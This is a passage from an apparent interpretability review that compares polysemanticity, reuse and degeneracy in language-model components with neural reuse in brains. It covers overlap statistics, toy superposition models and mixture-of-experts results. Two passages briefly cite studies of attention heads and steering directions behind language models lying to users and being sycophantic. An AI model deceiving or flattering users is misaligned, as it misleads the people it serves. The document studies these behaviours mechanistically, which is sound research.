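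| | Heads and whole layers of neurons | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

When circuits consisted of large components, ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole layers of neurons. Anderson's counts had a similar problem, since large regions of cortex looked more versatile than small ones. Single neurons were much more specific to a task, but the important ones varied so much between examples that few recurred throughout a task.

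Li and Subramani argue that tasks can share components without sharing an algorithm, because some components may be necessary for every task. This is a serious objection to inferring reuse from overlap alone. It is a weaker objection to the result of Merullo and colleagues, who counted only attention heads, included two tasks with much lower overlap and tested how the shared heads interact.

### What an overlap score depends on

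Researchers usually compare two circuits $A$ and $B$ using the Jaccard index, the number of components in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Some overlap will occur by chance. If each circuit is a random fraction $q$ of the model's components, the expected index is about $q/(2-q)$, which is 0.05% for the top 0.1% of components, 1% for the top 2% and 11% for the top 20%. An overlap of 10% would be far above chance in Han and colleagues' study, but not for circuits that each contain a fifth of the model. Even the 3.0% overlap between domains is far above chance, so the models can be modular even though their circuits share more neurons than random selection would produce.

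Important components also tend to lie in the same layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of heads involved in both lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), therefore uses a random baseline that accounts for layers. It also warns against reporting only the ratio of observed overlap to chance overlap. If a model has $N$ heads and each circuit contains $\sqrt{N}$ of them, chance predicts one shared head. Circuits that share half their heads would then have 10 times the overlap expected by chance in a model with 400 heads and 20 times in one with 1,600.

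The method for estimating importance can affect which components a circuit includes more than the task does. With heads and whole layers as components, Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits for the same task with an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while one of the methods gave an average of 0.56 for circuits of different tasks. The choice of ablation made less difference. Li and Subramani's main results held whether they replaced activations with zero or with an average, and so did Han and colleagues'.

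The rule for choosing heads can also lower the overlap score. *CASS* (2026) selects heads whose contribution to a task is unusually large compared with their average across tasks, and finds little overlap between many pairs of tasks. Such a rule tends to exclude heads that contribute a lot to every task, which are the ones a researcher studying reuse would want to find.

Two tasks may also share components because they require the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that a symbolic task and one in ordinary language used some of the same heads, but both tasks required a yes-or-no answer. The shared heads might therefore weigh evidence in both tasks or only help to produce the answer.

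### Whether a shared head performs one operation

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined what individual attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do across ordinary text. Earlier work had found that one head helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. The new study found that the same head also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The head's internal activations formed a separate cluster for each behaviour, which made the researchers fairly confident that it is polysemantic.

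Another head had seemed to specialize in multiple-choice questions, but in other texts, such as dialogues, it also copied information that the model had marked as relevant. The features that marked this information in different contexts were nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's weights mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head performs one general operation, but they cannot yet describe it precisely enough to test. Describing the head as copying "whatever is relevant" has the same weakness as describing a brain region as one that "holds information".

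An attention head can have several behaviours without superposition, because it can write in many directions and later components can distinguish its behaviours from its output alone. A neuron has only one output vector, so later components need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

Comparing a head's outputs can help show whether it does the same thing in two circuits. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied heads whose outputs represent the current task in words. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it, and they produced the same outputs in both cases. Heads shared between different tasks often produced different outputs for each task.

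One operation can produce different outputs when its inputs differ. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about connections between invented places and asked whether one of the connections was present. They then added a vector to an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, which made the models report on a different fact from the one in the written question. This worked on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers. Two later heads that had responded mainly to the original fact now responded mainly to the new one. An absolutist could say that both heads always read the relevant fact, while a contextualist could say that their role had changed.

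Mohapatra and Bassett also found that a head's effect depends on the components that receive its output. In versions of the two models trained further on such tasks, they made the same change to one head's output in different contexts. The squared response of a later head was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen when the fact in question could affect the answer. The first head's operation need not have changed, because later parts of the network could have processed the same signal differently.

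In the original models, the researchers also tried to predict the later head's response from the change in the earlier head. A rule fitted to the current task had 53.6% less error than the average of the two tasks' rules in Gemma, but only 5.0% less in Qwen, so the relationship between the heads was much more stable across tasks in Qwen. The researchers had to estimate these rules separately for each prompt, so it is still unclear whether a rule from one task would predict the heads' behaviour in an unfamiliar one.

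## How to tell polysemanticity, reuse and degeneracy apart

A component is polysemantic if it responds to several features, and it is reused if the circuits for several tasks include it. Degeneracy means that different components can perform the same function. Several tasks can depend on an attention head that has only one meaning, and a neuron with several meanings may matter to just one task. Each of the three properties can occur without the other two, so each needs its own test.

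| Relation | Held fixed | Varied | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity | The component | The features in the input | The component responds strongly to unrelated features and affects behaviour related to each |
| Reuse | The component | The task | Ablating the component impairs several tasks more than ablating comparable components does |
| Degeneracy | The function | The components available | Different components can each perform the function without the others |

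### A constructed example

Suppose a language model performs three tasks: repeating a name from earlier in the text, repeating an earlier number, and closing an open bracket. Head A copies the earlier token in the first two tasks. Neuron B responds to chess notation and to recipes, neither of which appears in the task prompts. Heads C and D can each close the bracket without the other. A researcher who knows none of this ablates the components and measures accuracy.

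| Ablated | Task 1 (name) | Task 2 (number) | Task 3 (bracket) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| C and D | 90% | 90% | 30% |

The row for A is good evidence of reuse. Both copying tasks depend on the head, and the unchanged score on task 3 makes it unlikely that the ablation damaged the whole model. But the numbers would be the same if A copied names and numbers in two different ways, or if it copied nothing and only supplied something that both tasks need. Li and Subramani examined the three attention heads shared by all six of their task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. One was an attention sink, which directed 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text token as to the body of the prompt, and may be necessary for every task. The other two attended to whichever tokens mattered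 for the current task, so they are better candidates for a shared operation. To find out what A does, the researcher would have to check which tokens it attends to and what it adds to the residual stream, then test whether "copies the token it attends to" holds for tokens outside both tasks.

B is the component with two unrelated meanings, but removing it changes nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and interventions on those responses affect the behaviour associated with both. Testing whether B is polysemantic therefore requires both chess games and recipes. If removing B made the model worse at predicting moves but not ingredients, B would not meet the definition, because it would respond to both concepts but have a known effect on the behaviour associated with only one.

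The last three rows suggest that C and D can substitute for each other. As with damage to two brain systems, the numbers do not show whether C and D work differently or are copies, or whether other components help. They also do not show which head normally closes the bracket. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes overdetermination, where several causes operate at once and each is sufficient alone, from preemption, where one cause operates and another would have taken its place. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of preemption. The researcher can tell the two apart by measuring D's contribution before and after removing C. Under preemption, D's contribution should be small until C is removed.

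### Each relation without the others

The attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the scores of words the model is about to repeat shows reuse with little sign of polysemanticity. Researchers studying narrow tasks had repeatedly found heads that pushed the model away from the right answer. McDougall and colleagues examined this one across ordinary text and found that its main role was suppressing repeats. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it can make "love" less likely, which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head did except this operation, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output. The remainder may include other jobs, but counting one meaning for each task in which the head appeared would still have greatly overestimated the number of meanings.

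*MonoQPM* (2026) describes an image classifier in which some features respond to several unrelated concepts. Its method splits each such feature into separate concepts by clustering the underlying patterns of active units. The classifier's design rules out superposition as the explanation. These features are polysemantic without being reused if classifying images counts as one task, whereas they are also reused if recognizing each class counts as a separate task.

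Heads C and D would be a case of degeneracy alone if they worked differently and did nothing except close brackets. A clean case like this is hard to find in a real model, because nobody can test a component on everything else it might do. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found part of the pattern in a Gemma 2 model prompted to be sycophantic in three different styles. Adding eight directions to the model's activations while it was answering neutrally reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for one style and 86% for another, but only 40% for the third. Removing such directions while the model was being sycophantic had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. For the first two styles, then, the directions are nearly sufficient and hardly necessary, as degeneracy predicts. However, these experiments do not identify the components that take over when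 the directions are removed.

### Mistakes that come from mixing them up

Some definitions of polysemanticity make it easy to mistake a component with many effects for one with many meanings. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) counts a head as polysemantic if removing it substantially changes how well a model distinguishes more than one visual feature, such as colour and shape. A head that only moved information from an object's location elsewhere would qualify, since the model would lose both colour and shape without it.

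Researchers can also miss reuse by comparing lists of components. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied the heads behind models' tendency to repeat material from their prompts. Searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly included a common part that also worked for other kinds of relation. Someone who looked only at the differences between the sets might conclude that the mechanisms were separate.

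A null ablation is probably the result that people misread most often. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models on questions about pictures that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, the effect was spread across 21 heads. Of the examples where removing the whole group changed the answer, 85.5% did not change when any single head was removed. Each head made a partial contribution that was too small to decide the answer in those examples; removing one reduced the lead of the answer based on prior knowledge by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Someone testing heads one at a time would have judged them irrelevant to those examples, and someone who had read about backup heads might have wrongly judged them degenerate. In PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3% of such examples were unchanged by removing any single head, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

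Something similar could be true of the rows for C and D. Suppose the correct bracket leads by 3 points, because C and D each add 2 and other components subtract 1. Removing either head leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers correctly. Removing both puts the correct bracket 1 point behind. Accuracy would follow the pattern in the table even though neither head changes its behaviour when the other is gone. If D were a true backup, removing C would hardly reduce the lead.

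Controls make a null result more informative. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested a model of gene activity that has 324 attention heads. Removing the heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation had no measurable effect on a prediction score of about 0.704. Removing 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697, a small drop that shows the test could detect a loss. Replacing the selected heads' attention patterns with uniform ones also made almost no difference. The selected heads might still have substitutes that only joint ablations would reveal, but there are too many combinations to try them all. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three.

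### Five criteria for a single meaning

Even with the right experiment, researchers have to decide what counts as one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper, identifies five criteria they use to call a unit monosemantic. The table applies these criteria to the neuron that promotes "John" for both a password-cracking program and the Gospel, and to the autoencoder feature for words starting with L that misses "lion", both discussed earlier.

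| Criterion | "John" neuron | L-word feature |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to a coherent set of inputs | Fails, if one judges by topic | Passes |
| It reliably detects a particular concept | Fails for either topic | Fails, because it misses "lion" |
| It has a short description in ordinary language | Passes, if the description covers its output | Passes, roughly |
| It has a single causal role | Passes on the known cases | Unknown from its activations |
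| Nobody can split it into smaller components | Depends on whether separating software from scripture explains more | Doubtful, since a larger dictionary may split it |

The paper argues that these criteria fall into three groups. Some provide inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity, and some describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. Only two define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. On this view, a neuron that tracks a quantity people have no name for could be monosemantic without having a short description. If the model used a neuron for two purposes, it could fail to be monosemantic even with perfectly coherent examples.

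Current monosemanticity scores mostly measure something other than how the model uses a feature. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes three. One measures how similar a feature's activating inputs are, another how well its activations separate labelled concepts, and the third how much adding or removing features changes a concept classifier's accuracy. A feature can score high on any of them even if the model uses it in two ways.

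Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, also distinguish the requirement that each unit represent only one concept from the requirement that each concept be represented by only one unit. Polysemanticity violates the first, and duplicate features violate the second. In hundreds of sparse autoencoders, they found that the features contributing most to total activation tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant. Averaging all features equally can hide this, because the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input.

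Descriptions of rare features are also hard to check with random samples. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds only to Socrates and to Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A sample of 1,000 tokens would have roughly a 90% chance of containing neither, so it usually could not show whether a description covers both.

### How finely to count functions

The number of meanings also depends on the list of features one starts with. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) scores a neuron by dividing its strongest response to any feature by the sum of its positive responses to all of them:

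$$r = \frac{\max_j h(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0, h(F_j))}.$$

Here $h(F_j)$ is the neuron's activation when only feature $j$ is present (the original formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). A neuron counts as monosemantic if $r$ exceeds 0.999, a threshold the paper describes as arbitrary. For a neuron that responds equally to the seven days of the week, $r$ is 1 if "day of the week" is one feature, but 1/7, or about 0.14, if each day is a separate feature.

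The same choice arises for the attention heads that Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe in *Successor Heads*. These heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second", and the researchers tested them on eight sequences, including numbers, months and letters. One could say that such a head has eight functions, or that it has one, which is to move to the next item.

The evidence favours a single operation. In Pythia-1.4B, a classifier trained to read the last digit of numerals from the model's activations also worked on the other seven sequences, where it was right for 94 of 102 items. For example, it assigned "February" to 2. Gould and colleagues could also combine the position encoded in a Roman numeral with the code for months to get the right month, even though they had not used Roman numerals to find the position code. This failed only for I, V and X, which the model can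 wrongly process as letters. But the head did not always produce the right successor from such recombined codes, so the case for a single operation is incomplete. The researchers still call these heads polysemantic, because they also do unrelated jobs such as completing acronyms.

A poorly chosen list of operations can make attention heads look more mixed than they are. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of 1,024 heads into twelve operations, leaving out attention sinks. For the median head, the largest operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention. But the list separates reading tokens 9–16 places back from reading tokens 17–64 places back, so a head that reads everything from 9 to 64 places back would count as doing two operations.

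Anderson's counts for brain regions have the same weakness. His eleven domains included performing, inhibiting and observing actions as separate domains. A region active only in these three counts as serving three domains, but it would count as serving one if he had used a single domain for action. Anderson's distinction between a circuit's working and its uses does not solve this, because someone still has to decide how broadly to describe the working.

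Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neither brains nor networks have one correct decomposition. An explanation of a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while an explanation of the firing itself divides it into the opening and closing of ion channels. The useful level depends on what the researcher wants to explain or change.

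Some counts are still better supported than others. A broad description gains support when it predicts cases that nobody used to formulate it, as with the Roman numerals, and a finer one gains support when an intervention can separate the functions it distinguishes. If someone could stop a successor head from advancing months without affecting days, that would be a reason to count two functions. Similarly, "recognizing individuals expertly" treats faces and birds as one function of the fusiform face area. If disturbing the area in bird experts left them unable to tell birds apart but still able to recognize faces, that would be a reason to count two.

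## Limited capacity as a cause of sharing

A network with more features to represent than dimensions must either share dimensions or leave features out. Brains also have limited neurons, energy and room for connections, so a shortage of resources could explain sharing in both systems. The evidence is strongest for small artificial networks, where researchers can vary the shortage and observe the effect on sharing.

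### When two features should share a dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features and then restore it. The input $x$ has one number for each feature. A weight matrix $W$ compresses it to a shorter list, $h = Wx$, and the network's output is

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx + b),$$

where $b$ is a list of constants called biases. Each feature has a sparsity, the probability that it is zero on a given input, and an importance, which sets how heavily training penalizes errors in it.

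Suppose two equally important features must pass through one dimension. Each is active with probability $p$, and an active feature's value is uniform between 0 and 1. One solution gives the features opposite signs and no bias, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$ and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first feature is active, at 0.6, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which are both right. If the values are 0.6 and 0.2, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2. When both features are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6. The expected squared error, summed over both outputs, is therefore $2 \times p^2/6 = p^2/3$.

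The other solution keeps the first feature exactly and always outputs the mean of the second, $p/2$. Its mean squared error is the variance of the second feature, $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing has a lower error if $p^2/3 < p/3 - p^2/4$, which means $p < 4/7$.

| Probability that each feature is active | Cost of sharing | Cost of keeping one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
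| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |

Sharing works well for rare features because they are seldom active together. It is less useful when one feature matters much less than the other. If errors in the second feature count a tenth as much, then by the same calculation sharing is better only when $p$ is below 0.16.

The ReLU is essential because without it, a first feature of 0.6 would produce −0.6 in the second output. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

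The calculation compares only two solutions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes a third, found by Tom McGrath, in which both features have the same sign and the network does not distinguish them. In the example above, each output would be the average of the two features, and the loss would be the same as for keeping one.

When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important features if all five were usually active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

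### Dividing dimensions by importance

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how a network should divide its dimensions among many features. If $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the feature's capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features whose vectors have equal length and point in opposite directions have a capacity of ½ each. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

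The best allocation gives capacity to the features where it reduces the loss most. The most important features each get a whole dimension, the most one feature can use, and the least important get none. Features in between share dimensions, and at the optimum a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to add up the squares of its input features, weighted by importance, with fewer neurons than features. The answer depends on kurtosis, $k$, which for features with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. If $k$ is above 3, a feature with importance $v_i$ should get

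$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $\lambda$ makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. For example, a feature that is active on one input in 11, always with the same size and equally often positive or negative, has a kurtosis of 11. Suppose four such features have importances of 2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and the network has two dimensions. Then $\lambda$ is 1, and the features get capacities of 1, ½, ½ and 0.

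If $k$ is 3 or less, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. In this model, therefore, a shortage of dimensions alone does not cause features to share them. The features must also have high enough kurtosis, for example because they are rarely active.

### Sharing with room to spare

Features can also share a neuron when there are enough neurons for all of them. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Before training, random weights make one neuron respond slightly more than the others to a given feature. Training can increase this difference until that neuron alone represents the feature. If the same neuron happens to respond most to two features, it may end up representing both. Incidental polysemanticity can result from regularization, here a penalty that encourages a network to use few neurons for each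 feature, or from noise in the neurons.

With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, and each pair has a $1/m$ chance of starting with the same leading neuron. For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that makes about eight pairs, even though there are 16 neurons for every feature. In about half of these pairs, the neuron's weights for the two features have opposite signs, so it can represent one feature with positive activation and the other with negative activation, as in the worked case. This arrangement had no disadvantage in the toy model because its training inputs never contained two features at once. Training would tend to separate features that sometimes occur together, so the effect may be smaller in real networks.

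A neuron may respond to two features even when their directions are at right angles. This happens, for example, when two tasks use separate subspaces of the same neurons, so their features share neurons but not dimensions.

Noise is a reason to spread features over several neurons. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024), the noise comes from dropout. If dropout switches off 20% of the neurons in every layer, a code with no redundancy loses 20% of its remaining information at each layer, leaving 33% after five layers. A redundant code can in principle preserve 80% of the network's original capacity through all five. Such a code uses more neurons for each feature, so a network might use spare neurons to protect its features instead of separating them.

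Some apparent sharing may come from how researchers measure it. A neuron that responds to both a river bank and a bank that lends money may be detecting the word "bank" before the model distinguishes the word's meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that shared word forms account for most of the overlap that standard metrics count as superposition.

Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model, according to Shi, Li and colleagues.

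### Computing with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues' main toy networks only had to return the features they received, but a useful layer must also compute new ones. Shi, Li and colleagues describe a design by Hänni and colleagues (2024) for detecting every pair of active features in a long list. Each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. To detect whether features 3 and 8 are both active, a readout averages the many neurons connected to both, each of which also serves many other pairs. Those other pairs will activate some of these neurons too, but the error is small if few features are active.

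Computing takes more room than storage. Adler and Shavit (2024) compared the two for networks with a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision for each weight. The number of dimensions needed to store features grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, if few are active at once. The number of neurons needed to compute any chosen list of pairs grows slightly faster than the square root of the list's length. A list 100 times as long would need over ten times as many neurons, but storing its results would need only a few more dimensions. This fits Linsefors's argument that the residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do.

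These results concern very large networks, and the formulas can be useless at realistic sizes. One version of the pair-detecting design needs a number of neurons proportional to $(\log d)^8$ for $d$ features. With base-2 logarithms, that factor is about 25 billion for a million features.

It is also unclear how often training finds such solutions. Shi, Li and colleagues recount a dispute over a 50-neuron network trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that this network had a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and took this as evidence of computation in superposition. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the network's design had accidentally mixed the features in its target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network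 on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they instead used the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors much more heavily, the network used five to seven neurons for each feature, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

Neurons were equally scarce in both cases, but the network shared them in only one. How a network handles a shortage evidently depends on which errors its training penalizes.

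### Tests of the capacity account

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, relieved the shortage by adding neurons. Their networks had to decide whether a logical formula was true. In one experiment, the formula had eight groups of four variables and was true if every variable in at least one group was true. The researchers took a network with eight neurons, split each neuron into two and divided its incoming connections between them, keeping the total number of non-zero weights the same. After further training, accuracy was 99.4% if the split kept each group's variables together and 88.7% if it was random. The original network, given the same amount of training, reached 78.7%.

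The overlap between features also fell, and the gains were generally largest for networks with many groups and few neurons. Sharing therefore reduced accuracy in these networks, as we would expect if a shortage of neurons caused the sharing. Kong and colleagues obtained similar gains in image classifiers but have not tested transformers.

The capacity account also implies that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token, should have less superposition than ordinary networks, as Elhage and colleagues predicted. In an ordinary network, every extra neuron adds to the computation for every input. If a network ran only the neurons it needed for each input, it could replace one shared neuron with several dedicated ones and do little extra computation, because most of them would be idle at any moment. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition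 in Mixture of Experts*, found the predicted pattern in toy models, which became more monosemantic as they used a smaller share of their experts.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained classifiers to recognize 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, from the activations of one or more neurons in 12 language models. Classifiers that used a single neuron did better on mixture-of-experts models than on dense ones. They did better on OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token, than on the dense OLMo-7B, so total size does not explain the difference. They also did better on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts at a time, than on Mixtral, which uses a quarter.

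This test probably makes the mixture-of-experts models look better than they are. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best expert from any layer and tested it only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. A neuron can also detect one concept reliably and still respond to another that the test leaves out.

### Superposition and the size of language models

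Larger language models make better predictions, and superposition may be part of the reason. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) describes toy models trained on features that occurred with different frequencies. The researchers controlled superposition with weight decay, a standard training method that shrinks weights. With strong weight decay, the models represented the most frequent features and dropped the rest. When the method was reversed to encourage weights to grow, the models represented nearly all the features in overlapping directions. Models of the same width, trained on the same data, could therefore either drop features or share dimensions.

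In the models with strong superposition, the typical squared overlap between two directions was proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. Interference causes most of the loss in such models, so the loss also fell roughly as $1/m$ unless a few features were much more frequent than the others.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps in the matrix that produces the model's final scores. The overlaps were also roughly proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91}$, so doubling the width removes about 47% of it.

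The match is suggestive, but the researchers measured overlaps only in the final matrix. Shi, Li and colleagues point out that this does not show what reduces the loss in the rest of the network. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth should also affect the loss.

### What brains have to economize on

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Some of that energy goes on firing, and some on maintaining neurons and connections whether they fire or not. If maintaining neurons took most of the energy, a brain would save energy by using each neuron for several purposes. If firing took most of it, the brain could have many specialized neurons that are usually silent, much as a mixture-of-experts model can have many experts that are usually inactive.

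Efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory systems carry as much useful information as they can with limited resources, does not always predict that neurons will be shared. One version, sparse coding, represents each image with a few active neurons from a large set, which reduces activity but requires more neurons.

Mixing can also make information harder to recover. Shi, Li and colleagues describe calculations by Orhan and Ma (2015) for neurons that respond to an average of two stimuli. In the cases Orhan and Ma compared, a decoder recovered each stimulus less accurately when the neurons' responses were mixed than when their strength was halved. Unlike the ReLU in the toy models, these decoders could not use a threshold to remove interference. Mixed selectivity can make a readout more flexible, but this sometimes takes extra neurons, so a shortage of neurons does not explain mixed selectivity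 well.

Anderson argues that evolution favours reusing old circuits mainly because reuse requires less development and evolutionary change than building new ones. Even a brain with plenty of spare tissue could therefore reuse a circuit because it was already available.

When a new ability needs an operation that a distant circuit already performs, reusing that circuit avoids building a second one but requires long connections. Reuse therefore saves resources only if those connections use fewer than a local copy would. The need to limit wiring thus favours keeping the parts of one function close together.

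Studies by Christopher Cherniak and others, which Anderson cites, provide good evidence that wiring length matters. They found that the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, the branches of mammalian neurons and the arrangement of 57 areas in the cat's cortex all came close to minimizing the total length of the connections. Anderson considers this compatible with reuse, because areas that often work together can lie close together even if each belongs to several networks. But the results do not favour reuse over specialized regions, which are equally compatible with short wiring.

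### What happens when capacity grows

The explanations make different predictions about a system that gets more room while the number of useful features or tasks stays the same.

| Cause of sharing | Prediction when capacity grows |
|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | Sharing disappears once every useful feature can have its own dimension |
| Coincidence at the start of training | Sharing falls in proportion to the number of neurons, but some remains when there are enough for every feature |
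| Protection against noise | Features may continue to spread over several neurons |
| Reuse of an existing operation | Sharing continues as long as a second copy costs more than a connection to the first |

In practice, the number of useful features rarely stays the same as a network grows. Elhage and colleagues tested networks with many more features than dimensions, and found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network represented, so the number of features per dimension did not change. The capacity account predicts less sharing only when a network begins to run out of useful features, so it is compatible with a large model that has a lot of superposition.

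The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Kong and colleagues' results support a shortage of neurons as a cause of sharing. Liu and colleagues found overlaps that shrink with width but do not disappear. Merullo and colleagues found that the ten most important heads for names and for colours overlapped less in the larger GPT-2 models they studied, although heads outside the top ten may still have been shared. If Cammarata's improved version of InceptionV1 made almost all the neurons in the last layer interpretable without adding any, a shortage of neurons cannot fully explain the original network's polysemantic neurons.

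There is hardly any comparable evidence for brains. Marshall and Kirchner compared how quickly the variation in a neural population's activity falls off from its main patterns to its minor ones, with a faster drop indicating a more redundant code. It fell off quickly in the visual cortex of mice and macaques, and slowly in zebrafish and in small artificial networks trained without dropout. Larger brains may therefore use some of their extra neurons for redundancy, but three species that differ in many other ways are not enough to establish this. Anderson's counts come only from humans, so they cannot show whether animals with more cortex reuse it less.

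The explanations also differ on which functions should share a part. Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. Anderson expects tasks to share a circuit when they need the same operation, even if people often do them together. Finger awareness and arithmetic fit his account, as does the addition feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for both sums and journal dates. A network with unlimited neurons might still use one addition mechanism for both, since training on either task could improve the mechanism for the other.

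Limited resources probably encourage sharing in both brains and networks, but the evidence does not point to a single cause. The toy models show why unrelated features might overlap in a fixed number of dimensions, whereas Anderson explains why a useful circuit might acquire new tasks. Researchers could separate these effects in networks by training models of different widths on a fixed set of known features and tasks. If unrelated features overlapped less in wider models but related tasks still used the same components, limited capacity would explain the superposition but not the reuse.

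## Learning to read and fine-tuning as reuse of existing circuits

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have given the brain a circuit for reading. Yet literate adults in many cultures have a visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the left temporal lobe that responds more to writing than to other images. Language models also gain new skills when developers fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In both cases, researchers can compare the system before and after it learns to study how far the new skill depends on existing circuits.

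### Neuronal recycling

In *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007), Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that people learn to read by converting circuits that evolved for something else, a process they call neuronal recycling. A suitable circuit must be "sufficiently close to the required function and sufficiently plastic" (quoted in *A cultural side effect*). The region that becomes the word area qualifies because it already recognizes shapes at different sizes and positions, handles fine detail and connects to language areas. Neuronal recycling happens within one lifetime, whereas Anderson's massive redeployment mostly concerns reuse over evolutionary time.

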